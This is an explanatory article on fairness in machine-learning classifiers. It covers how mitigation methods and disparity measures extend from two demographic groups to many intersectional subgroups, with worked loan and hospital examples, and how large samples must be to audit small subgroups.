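# Fairness Mitigation Across Many Demographic Subgroups, and the Sample Sizes That Intersectional Groups Require

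## Group fairness, the three kinds of mitigation, and the step from two groups to many

Group fairness is the requirement that a decision procedure treat demographic groups alike on average, so that men and women, for instance, receive loans at the same rate or are wrongly refused them at the same rate. In machine learning the procedure is usually a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. A classifier can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about some groups than about others, and researchers have devised many methods to reduce such disparities. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on these methods and found that most considered only two groups. But each person belongs to several groups at once, defined by race, gender, age and disability, and a classifier may perform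 worst for people who combine several disadvantages, such as older Black women. Datasets also tend to contain few of these people.

### Three criteria for two groups

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its past loans. Each record holds some features of the borrower (income, debts, length of employment) and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Training produces a formula that converts a new applicant's features into a score S, the estimated probability of repayment. The bank approves applicants whose score is above a threshold. The decision Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so the classifier is binary.

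A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race, gender or age that should not lead the bank to treat people unfairly. Which attributes are protected depends on the application (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). *AI Fairness 360*, the paper cited here, introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit. Deleting A from the records does not guarantee fair treatment, because other features often predict A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these features redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

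Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women and 100 men apply, and that 80 of the women and 50 of the men would repay.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

If the bank approves 68 women and 50 men, it misses demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to this criterion because it ignores who would repay. A bank could choose carefully among the men and carelessly among the women and still pass if the approval rates matched. They add that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few or no members of one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, as they do here.

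Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this requires the groups to have equal true positive rates, the approval rates among people who would repay. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, the approval rates among people who would default. Suppose the bank approves 64 of the 80 women who would repay and 4 of the 20 who would default, and 40 of the 50 men who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would default. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the bank approves 68% of the women and 50% of the men. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

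Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. Among people with a score of v, a fraction v should have the predicted outcome, and as a fairness criterion this must hold within each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = v, A = a) = v, for every score v and every group a

If 100 women and 100 men receive a score of 0.75, then 75 in each group should repay their loans. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why this is desirable in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If the same score meant 90% repayment for women and 60% for men, a loan officer would have an incentive to interpret it differently depending on the applicant's gender.

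These criteria conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). The conditions on averages generalise equal error rates to scores. In the loan example, the error rates are equal, but 64 of the 68 approved women repay (94%), compared with 40 of the 50 approved men (80%), so approval indicates a higher chance of repayment for a woman than for a man. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Later analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with the critics'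 finding.

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) draws the usual conclusion that practitioners have to choose a criterion to suit the setting. That choice is harder to avoid with more groups, because two groups may have nearly equal base rates, but forty will almost never all have the same one.

### Where each kind of mitigation intervenes

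Methods for reducing disparity fall into three families based on when they act. Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some publications in more than one family.

Pre-processing changes the training data. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes the aim as weakening the correlation between protected attributes and the features or outcomes a model learns from. Reweighing, a common method, assigns a weight to each combination of group and outcome, so that some borrowers count more than others in training. Another method edits the feature values but keeps the order of people within each group. The bank needs access to the training data and permission to alter them, but it can then use any learning algorithm. According to Ferrara, altered data may lose legitimate,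 predictive patterns, and these methods often lack strong guarantees about the final model's accuracy.

In-processing changes the training procedure. Ordinary training searches for the model f with the smallest error on past cases. An in-processing method might search instead for the smallest value of

error(f) + λ · disparity(f)

where the number λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a given reduction in disparity. Other methods impose a hard limit on the disparity, or train a second model to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions and adjust the classifier until the guesses fail. All of this requires access to the training code. As Caton and Haas (2020) point out in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey, the quantity that training optimises has to be open to modification, and it sometimes is not. In return, Ferrara writes, these methods typically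 reach the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, though each works only with particular kinds of model.

Post-processing changes the model's outputs and leaves the data and the model alone. The bank might set a different approval threshold for each group, or reverse some decisions at random with probabilities that depend on the group. This suits a bank that has bought its scoring system and cannot see inside it. Caton and Haas describe the requirement as access to the predictions and the protected attribute, which is enough to apply an adjustment. To work out an adjustment for equalized odds, the method of Hardt and colleagues also needs a sample of people in every group whose true outcomes the bank knows, because it must estimate the error rates it equalises.

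### Three meanings of "many groups"

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) distinguishes several situations that "many groups" can describe. The bank might record race in five categories, gender in two and age in four bands.

- If it considers race alone, it has five groups, and each applicant belongs to exactly one.
- If it considers the three attributes one at a time, it has 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 marginal groups. These overlap: a Black woman of 65 belongs to the group of Black applicants, the group of women and the group in the oldest band.
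- If it considers every combination, it has 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 intersectional subgroups, and each applicant again belongs to exactly one.

M attributes with two values each define 2M marginal groups and 2^M intersectional subgroups. A collection that also includes partial combinations, such as Black women of any age, has 3^M groups, counting the whole population as one.

Applying a two-group method to one attribute after another fails for all three kinds of mitigation, as Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. New weights chosen for gender disturb the weights chosen earlier for race. A model retrained for gender is no longer constrained to be fair on race. Reversing decisions to help one gender can upset the balance between races that earlier reversals produced. In their tests of 11 methods on five datasets, improving fairness on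 one attribute without trying to protect the other reduced fairness on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average.

So a method has to handle the attributes together. This doesn't settle whether it should equalise across the 11 marginal groups or the 40 subgroups. The argument for using the subgroups predates the machine-learning literature.

### Intersectionality and fairness gerrymandering

Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had employed white women before 1964. It recommended that the plaintiffs join a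 separate race case and refused to consider race and sex in combination, wary of creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw called this way of thinking a single-axis framework. Under it, courts recognise what happens to white women as sex discrimination and what happens to Black men as race discrimination, and they protect Black women only where their experience matches one or the other. Crenshaw proposed intersectionality as the alternative and compared discrimination to an accident at a crossing, which may be caused by cars from one direction or several. Black women may suffer from racism, sexism, both together, or treatment aimed at Black women specifically.

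Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the technical work on subgroups back to this idea. They cite software that classifies faces by gender, which had larger accuracy disparities for Black women than for women or Black people as a whole.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how a single-axis test can completely miss such a pattern. A population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else.

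| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an applicant pool has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a classifier that approves all the Black men and white women and no one else has a 50% approval rate for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. It satisfies demographic parity exactly on each attribute, yet the approval rate for each of the four combinations is 50 points away from the overall rate, and Black women are never approved. Comparing true and false positive rates instead does not reveal the disparity. If each person's true outcome is an independent coin toss, both rates are also 50% in every marginal group and 0% or 100% in every combination. Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering, a term that covers both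 accidental and deliberate cases.

The trick works because a marginal group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so high and low rates can cancel out. The approval rate for women is the rate for Black women times their share of all women, plus the rate for white women times theirs, here ½ · 0% + ½ · 100% = 50%. If all the subgroup rates are equal, the marginal rates must be equal too, so fairness on the subgroups carries over to the marginal groups. Yang and colleagues proved this for a broad class of fairness measures, and showed that fairness on the marginal groups does not guarantee fairness on the subgroups.

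Real disparities seldom cancel exactly, but partial cancellation can still hide large gaps between subgroups. Chen and colleagues give an example in which white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women receive favourable decisions at rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. If the four subgroups are of equal size, the gap is 20 points between men and women and 10 points between white and non-white people, but 30 points between white men and non-white women.

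In practice, the added benefit of mitigating bias for subgroups can be modest. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) compared mitigation for marginal groups with mitigation for subgroups, using models built from the records of two emergency departments. Subgroup mitigation lowered calibration error within subgroups by a further 5.7% to 11.1%, and false negative rates by a further 4.5%.

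### Two separate problems

Much of the work on two-group fairness assumes one privileged group and one unprivileged group, so its methods have to be restated for forty groups. Reject option classification, a post-processing method in the toolkit of Bellamy and colleagues, decides borderline cases in favour of the unprivileged group and against the privileged one. With forty subgroups, somebody has to decide which count as privileged and which as unprivileged. The difference between the groups is also no longer a single number. The mathematics often extends easily, though. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that their definitions extend to more than two groups, and Hardt and colleagues note that a central proof behind their post-processing method carries over directly to an attribute with more than two values.

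Finding enough data is a separate problem that better mathematics does not solve. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside. With one two-valued attribute and one two-valued outcome, both reasonably balanced, their method depends on eight probabilities (two groups, two outcomes, two decisions), which a sample can estimate very accurately. With forty subgroups, the method depends on 160 probabilities, and the subgroups are no longer balanced in size. Yang and colleagues observe that some intersectional subgroups are often empty in a finite sample.

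Crenshaw had already described such a plaintiff in *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, where a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case from statistics on Black women alone, and the court counted only those it considered qualified. Black women were two supervisors short of the expected number, and the court declined to infer discrimination from that shortfall.

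## How disparity is defined when there are many groups

With two groups, a disparity is a single number, such as the difference between a bank's approval rates for men and women. With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 6 pairs for four groups and 780 for forty. A bank that wants one figure needs a rule for combining these comparisons. Several rules are in common use, and the choice of rule can change which of two classifiers counts as fairer.

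### One example, seven measures

This example uses the four approval rates from Chen and colleagues' illustration, along with invented shares of applicants that are very unequal across the subgroups.

| Subgroup | Group share | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 50% |
| Non-white men | 5% | 40% |
| White women | 46% | 30% |
| Non-white women | 1% | 20% |

Weighting each group's approval rate by the group's share gives an overall approval rate of 40%. In the formulas below, r_g is the approval rate of group g, w_g is its share and r is the overall rate. Most of the formulas work equally well with another rate, such as the true positive rate.

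The usual summary is the largest gap:

max r_g − min r_g = 50% − 20% = 30 points

For equalized odds, Chen and colleagues add each group's true positive rate and false positive rate, then take half the difference between the highest and lowest sums, so only the two extreme groups affect the result. Disparities in the two rates can cancel. If one group has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and another has 60% and 40%, both sums are 100%, so the measure is zero even though the groups differ by 30 points on each rate. Reporting the largest gap in each rate separately is safer.

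A second approach compares each group with the whole population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) presents this as the typical definition in the literature, under which a classifier is fair if |r_g − r| is small for every group. The largest difference in the example is 20 points, for non-white women. A large group pulls the overall rate towards its own, which makes its difference smaller. Comparing each group with everyone outside it removes this effect and multiplies the difference by 1/(1 − w_g). White men are 10 points above the overall rate but 19 points above everyone else, while the difference for non-white women only grows from 20 points to 20.2.

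The lowest-to-highest ratio, min r_g / max r_g, is 20/50 = 0.4. The 80% rule in US employment guidelines also uses a ratio, treating a value below 0.8 between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group as evidence of adverse impact. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The agency responsible has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

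The difference between groups' approval rates can change while the ratio stays the same. If the bank halved all four approval rates, the largest gap would fall from 30 points to 15, but the ratio would stay at 0.4. The ratio also depends on whether the bank counts approvals or refusals. For refusals it is 50/80 = 0.625.

Worst-group performance is min r_g, here 20%. Gohar and Cheng connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are permissible but the worst-off group should do as well as possible. The measure suits accuracy or true positive rates better than approval rates, since a bank could get a perfect approval score by lending to everyone.

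Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's difference from the whole by the group's share, and take the largest result:

max w_g · |r_g − r|

The score is 0.48 · 0.10 = 0.048 for white men, 0.046 for white women, 0 for non-white men and 0.01 · 0.20 = 0.002 for non-white women. The classifier's score is the largest of these, 0.048, which comes from the subgroup that the bank treats best. A classifier passes if its score is at most a chosen tolerance, γ. For false positive rates, the weight is the fraction of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative true outcome.

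Differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed as an alternative, uses ratios and has no weights. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every two subgroups g and h,

ln [ P(Ŷ = y | g) / P(Ŷ = y | h) ] ≤ ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the classifier's score. In the example, approvals give ln(50/20) = 0.92 and refusals give ln(80/50) = 0.47, so ε is 0.92. Since e^0.92 is about 2.5, no subgroup has more than 2.5 times another's chance of either outcome. The 80% rule corresponds to ε = 0.22, but differential fairness at that level is stricter because it also compares refusal rates. Two groups with approval rates of 95% and 90% pass the 80% rule, but their refusal rates of 5% and 10% give ε = 0.69.

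Suppose the bank can make one of two changes. Change A raises the approval rate of non-white women from 20% to 40%. Change B sets the rates of white men and white women to 40% and leaves non-white women at 20%.

| Measure | Original | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 30 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Largest difference from the whole | 20 points | 10.2 points | 19.8 points |
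| Largest difference from the rest | 20.2 points | 18.9 points | 20 points |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group approval rate | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Size-weighted measure | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The largest gap is the same after either change. Change A is better on five of the other measures, but it hardly affects the size-weighted score, which Change B cuts by 96%. Either change can reasonably be called better, depending on the question. Among 100,000 applicants, Change A gives 200 more loans to non-white women, while Change B gives 4,800 fewer loans to white men and 4,600 more to white women.

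### Size-weighting and small groups

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, by Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), offers a helpful reading of the size-weighted measure. Multiplying out the formula gives

w_g · |r_g − r| = |P(g and approved) − P(g) · P(approved)|

This is the group's surplus or shortfall of approvals, compared with the number expected if approval were independent of membership, as a fraction of all applicants.

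A subgroup with a 1% share and a 50-point disparity scores 0.01 · 0.50 = 0.005. Among 100,000 applicants, it has 1,000 members and receives 500 fewer approvals than it would with no disparity. A group with half the population and a one-point disparity has the same score, because it also receives 500 fewer approvals, spread over 50,000 people. Since no disparity can exceed 100 points, a group's score can't exceed its share. If the bank sets γ at 0.01, every subgroup with a share below 1% passes, however badly the bank treats it.

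Foulds and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a majority group receives the favourable outcome 80% of the time and a minority group receives it 10% of the time. The size-weighted score is 0.7 · p · (1 − p), where p is the minority's share of the population. This score is 0.175 when the groups are equal in size and 0.007 when the minority's share is 1%. The differential fairness score is ln 8 = 2.08 in both cases.

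Gohar and Cheng object that weighting disparities by group size may leave small subgroups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. Foulds and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained one classifier on the COMPAS records with a penalty on the size-weighted measure and another with a penalty on differential fairness. The first did not reduce the size-weighted disparities of small groups. The second reduced disparities for groups of all sizes, and its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 70.0% for a classifier trained without a penalty.

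Kearns and colleagues weight disparity by group size for a statistical reason. Their definition combines two tolerances, one for how small a group must be for an auditor to ignore it and one for how far a group's rate may differ from the overall rate, and they write that estimation requires both. Suppose the bank approved two of the four members of a subgroup in a sample. This would happen about 15% of the time whether the subgroup's true approval rate was 20% or 80%, so four decisions are too few to verify any unweighted limit on the disparity. Foulds and colleagues accept that the error in the size-weighted score depends on the total sample size, whereas their own guarantee needs a reasonable number of people from every subgroup. They expect to have enough in applications with two or three protected attributes.

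The statistical argument is a good reason to withhold a guarantee from small subgroups, but a much weaker reason to give them a good score. A score of 0.002 can come from a large group that the bank treats almost equally or from a tiny one that it treats very badly, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. An auditor could avoid this by reporting the two tolerances separately, listing the disparities for groups large enough to measure and then the groups that are too small.

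Němeček and colleagues, who use the size-weighted measure, acknowledge that neglecting small subgroups is a shortcoming, but they see value in checking every subgroup that can be checked. Gohar and Cheng warn that leaving out subgroups for statistical or computational convenience risks repeating the gerrymandering these measures were meant to prevent.

### From subgroups to marginal groups

If a model satisfies differential fairness across all combinations of the attributes, it also satisfies it for each attribute alone, with the same ε. Foulds and colleagues prove this using the fact that an average lies between the smallest and largest values averaged.

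1. Choose an outcome, such as approval. Let L be the lowest rate of that outcome in any subgroup and H the highest. Differential fairness on the subgroups means that ln(H/L) ≤ ε.
2. The rate for a marginal group, such as women or men, is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, as in the gerrymandering example.
3. The rates for women and men therefore both lie between L and H.
4. So the ratio between the rates for women and men, whichever is on top, is at most H/L, and its logarithm is at most ε.
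5. The argument applies to every outcome, every attribute and every partial combination of attributes.

For the same reason, disparity between marginal groups can be no worse than disparity between subgroups, whether it is measured by the largest gap or by the lowest-to-highest ratio.

The converse fails. In the gerrymandering example of Kearns and colleagues, where the classifier approves only Black men and white women, ε is 0 for race and 0 for gender because every marginal group has a 50% approval rate. For the combinations it is infinite, because two subgroups have an approval rate of zero. Foulds and colleagues give a milder case with invented university admissions, adapted from data on kidney stone treatments:

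| Admission rate | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 73.0% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

Here ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the combinations. Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate within each race but at a lower rate overall, because most of them belong to the race with the lower admission rate. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can change which gender appears to be favoured, but it cannot make ε for gender or race alone higher than ε for the combinations.

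The size-weighted measure lacks this property, because merging subgroups also adds up their shares. If two subgroups each have a 25% share and are each 10 points below the overall rate, each scores 0.025, but together they score 0.05. Foulds and colleagues found this effect in the COMPAS data, where the size-weighted score fell from 0.0656 for gender alone to 0.0604 for race and gender combined, while ε rose from 0.93 to 1.32. Anyone using the size-weighted measure therefore also has to check the marginal groups and partial combinations. With five races, two genders and four age bands, there are 6 · 3 · 5 − 1 = 89 groups to check instead of 40.

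Admissions that are ε-differentially fair within every department of a university are not necessarily ε-differentially fair for the university as a whole, though Foulds and colleagues also claim that they are. Suppose one department admits 80% of men and 80% of women, and another admits 20% of each, so that ε is 0 within both. If 90% of men apply to the first and 90% of women to the second, the university admits 74% of men and 26% of women, and ε is about 1.05. The averaging proof works for subgroups because it compares every subgroup with every other, but a check within departments does not compare men in one department with women in another.

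Because the subgroups are not weighted, a single small one can make the estimate of ε infinite or undefined. This happens when none of its few sampled members received an approval, as Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) note in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*. Smoothing the estimate by adding a small constant to every count avoids this, but with many attributes the result may depend mostly on the constant.

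### Levelling down

The bank could also eliminate every disparity in the loan example by cutting all four approval rates to 20%. The largest gap, the size-weighted score and ε would all be 0, and the lowest-to-highest ratio would be 1. Among 100,000 applicants, 20,000 fewer would receive a loan and nobody would gain one. Levelling down means closing a gap by harming the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. Even a bank that refuses everyone satisfies all of Kearns and colleagues' constraints.

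Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, give an example in which a classifier scores as fairer despite being worse for every group. Its true positive rate is 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off group, while a second classifier has rates of 65% and 95%. They use a version of differential fairness that compares groups only on the chosen performance measure, and a lower ε counts as fairer. Here ε is ln(60/50) = 0.18 for the first classifier and ln(95/65) = 0.38 for the second. This kind of harm is harder to notice when there are many subgroups, because most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off one, and overall accuracy may barely change.

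Maheshwari and colleagues looked for levelling down in four datasets of text and images. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they trained classifiers to detect smiling and used four attributes to define the subgroups. Ordinary training gave false positive rates of 8% for the best-off subgroup and 36% for the worst-off. FairGrad, a method that adjusts the weight of each group during training, raised these to 14% and 39%, yet ε improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. The improvement in ε is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the increase in the best-off subgroup's errors is at least as large as that variation. A method that trains a second model to predict the protected attributes lowered both false positive rates, to 7% and 32%, so levelling down was not inevitable.

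The study probably overstates how common levelling down is, because it counts any method under which either the best-off or the worst-off subgroup does worse than under ordinary training. One method on CelebA met this definition because it raised the best-off subgroup's false positive rate from 8% to 9%, but it also lowered the worst-off subgroup's from 36% to 34%, a trade-off many people would accept.

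To discourage levelling down, Maheshwari and colleagues propose α-intersectional fairness, a score that combines the worst-off group's performance with the disparity between groups. Lower scores are better:

α · (1 − worst) + (1 − α) · (relative disparity)

When α is 1, only the worst-off group matters, and when α is 0, only the disparity does. The published formula for relative disparity, (1 − best)/(1 − worst), reaches its maximum of 1 when all groups perform equally, which is when disparity should be lowest. Subtracting this ratio from 1 corrects the error and reproduces the paper's worked example. However, the scores in the paper's results appear to follow the published formula, so the best-off and worst-off rates are safer evidence than those scores.

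Even with the corrected score, the classifier that is better for both groups in the two-classifier example scores better only if α is above about 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default and 0.75 where protecting disadvantaged groups matters most. At both settings, the classifier that is worse for both groups still scores better. A more direct safeguard is to compare each group's performance with its performance under ordinary training, and to require a justification for any decline.

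Whether a loss to the better-off group is wasteful depends partly on what the classifier allocates. If the bank can make only a fixed number of loans, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another. Accuracy is not scarce in this way, and making a medical test less accurate for men does not help women. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that levelling down results from mathematical convenience and has no good legal or ethical justification. They call instead for levelling up, or improving the classifier for the groups it serves badly. They acknowledge that this can be slow and expensive, may require new data, and is not always possible when a system is already well designed. New data are hardest to obtain for the smallest subgroups.

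## How fast subgroups shrink, and how many people a fairness test needs

All of these measures require an estimated rate for every subgroup, and each attribute added to the definition divides the same people into more subgroups. As subgroups shrink, disparities become hard to distinguish from chance. An auditor can calculate roughly how many people are needed.

### Subgroup sizes

Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of subgroups. If 10,000 people were spread evenly, one attribute would leave 5,000 in each subgroup, five would leave about 313 and ten about 10. Attributes with more values increase the number faster. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* gives a European example with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Without including age, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592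 subgroups.

Real populations are spread unevenly across subgroups. Foulds and colleagues counted the subgroups in Adult, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Their count treated nationality as either US or other.

| Attributes | Subgroups | Average size | Median size | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 14,719 | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 4 | 7,360 | 5,195 | 963 |
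| Gender, nationality and race | 16 or 20 | 1,840 or 1,472 | 172 | 5 |

The averages can be calculated from the first median, because the median of two numbers is also their average. The last row has two possible averages because the original data has five values for race, two of which Foulds and colleagues merged in their experiments.

From the first row to the last, the average subgroup size falls by a factor of 8 or 10, the median by a factor of 86 and the minimum by a factor of about 1,800. An attribute with k values always divides the average by k. It also splits the smallest subgroup into k parts, and the smallest part has at most 1/k of the members. It has less than that if the split is uneven, as splits by nationality or race usually are. An even split by nationality would have halved the smallest subgroup of 9,216 people, but the new minimum is about a tenth of that size. If attributes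 are independent, their shares multiply, so values with shares of 30%, 10% and 1% define a subgroup with a share of 0.03%. That is 9 people in 30,000, while the average over 16 subgroups is 1,875.

Attributes are often not independent, and some combinations may not occur in a dataset at all. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, point out that the German Credit data, another common test set with 1,000 people, contain no single women, so no analysis of those records can show how a classifier treats single women.

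Merging categories keeps subgroups large, but a merged group's rate, like the rate for all women, can hide disparities within the group. Balashankar and Lees divide the Adult dataset into four subgroups by race and gender, with sizes from 2,129 (Black women) to 19,174 (white men). The four sizes add up to 32,561, the size of the entire training set, so the subgroups labelled Black must include everyone who is not white.

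### The sample size for comparing two groups

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect a disease that 10% of patients have. The classifier detects the disease in 80% of the ill patients in one group and 70% in another. An auditor who does not know these true positive rates can calculate how large a sample would probably reveal the difference.

1. If the auditor samples n ill patients from a group with a true rate of r, the estimated rate varies from sample to sample with variance r(1 − r)/n.
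2. The variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances. Here it is (0.80 · 0.20 + 0.70 · 0.30)/n = 0.37/n, and its square root is the standard error.
3. A test at the usual 5% significance level reports a disparity when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With no true disparity, that happens 5% of the time.
4. Statistical power is the probability that the test reports a disparity of a given size when it exists. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre.
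5. The true difference of 0.10 must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving 0.10 = 2.80 · √(0.37/n) gives n ≈ 290.

The auditor needs 290 ill patients from each group. Since only 10% of patients are ill, the auditor must examine about 2,900 patients per group to find them. Testing demographic parity requires fewer people, because everyone who receives a decision counts. Comparing approval rates of 80% and 70% takes 290 people per group, and the auditor doesn't need to know their true outcomes.

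The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the disparity, so halving the disparity roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last column below assumes a proportional sample, in which people are drawn at random from the whole population, and that each of the two groups makes up 1% of that population.

| True positive rates | Ill patients per group | Patients per group | Proportional sample |
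|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 360 | 36,000 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 1,090,000 |

Comparing one 1% subgroup with everyone else takes fewer people, because the estimate for everyone else is almost exact and nearly all the sampling error comes from the subgroup. If the subgroup's rate is 70%, about 166 ill members are enough, and a proportional sample of 166,000 people would include that many.

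A test with tens of people can detect only very large disparities. If each group has 30 ill patients, the test has about a 15% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%. A subgroup with 30 members in total would typically have only three ill patients.

The smallest subgroup in the Adult table has five members. If the approval rate for everyone else is 50%, five people with the same chance of approval would all be approved or all be refused 6.25% of the time, so even the most extreme result isn't significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation behind the sample-size formula also fails for groups this small, so *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a different test for them.

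### Sampling each group separately

An auditor who can choose people by group can get the same power with 5,800 patients instead of 290,000, by drawing 2,900 from each of the two subgroups. The auditor has to know each person's group before sampling, and must weight the groups by their population shares to estimate any overall rate.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the chosen measure in that group, rather than always sampling equal numbers. For a true positive rate r, the variance per person sampled is r(1 − r) divided by the prevalence, the share of the group that has the outcome. With rates of 80% and 70% and the same prevalence in both groups, this allocation reduces the total sample by less than 1% compared with equal numbers. The reduction is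 larger when prevalence differs. With the same rates, if 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second are ill, taking about 70% of the sample from the second group reduces the total from 15,700 patients to 13,600.

Singh and colleagues applied their formulas to a classifier that predicts whether people in a US census survey earn more than $50,000. They compared white and Black people and calculated the sample needed to detect each disparity they had observed, using the best allocation:

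| Measure | Disparity | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 6 points | 4,364 |
| Share of negative predictions that are correct | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

Black people made up 7% of the data, so a proportional sample would raise the first figure from 855 to about 3,400. An audit can therefore have ample data for one fairness criterion and far too little for another. Using the formulas also requires estimating the rates before the audit begins, from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

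These figures are for detecting any disparity. An auditor may instead want to show that a disparity exceeds a tolerated level. If the true disparity is 10 points and the tolerance is 5, the margin to detect is 5 points, so the auditor needs four times as many people, or about 1,160 ill patients per group.

Separate sampling cannot help when the subgroup has too few members to sample. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses data on 20,413 patients, only 508 of them Asian, to plan a model that predicts acute kidney injury. If 10% of the Asian patients had the outcome, that would give about 51 positive cases, well below the 166 needed in the hospital example even with a very large comparison group. One sample-size program recommends a minimum of 511 patients for building the model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian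 patients.

### When a test finds no disparity

Small samples miss most disparities, so a test that finds none is weak evidence of fairness. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) recommend an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses how much difference is acceptable, and concludes that the classifier is fair only if the data rule out anything larger. In their examples, the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the disadvantaged group's rate to the privileged group's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

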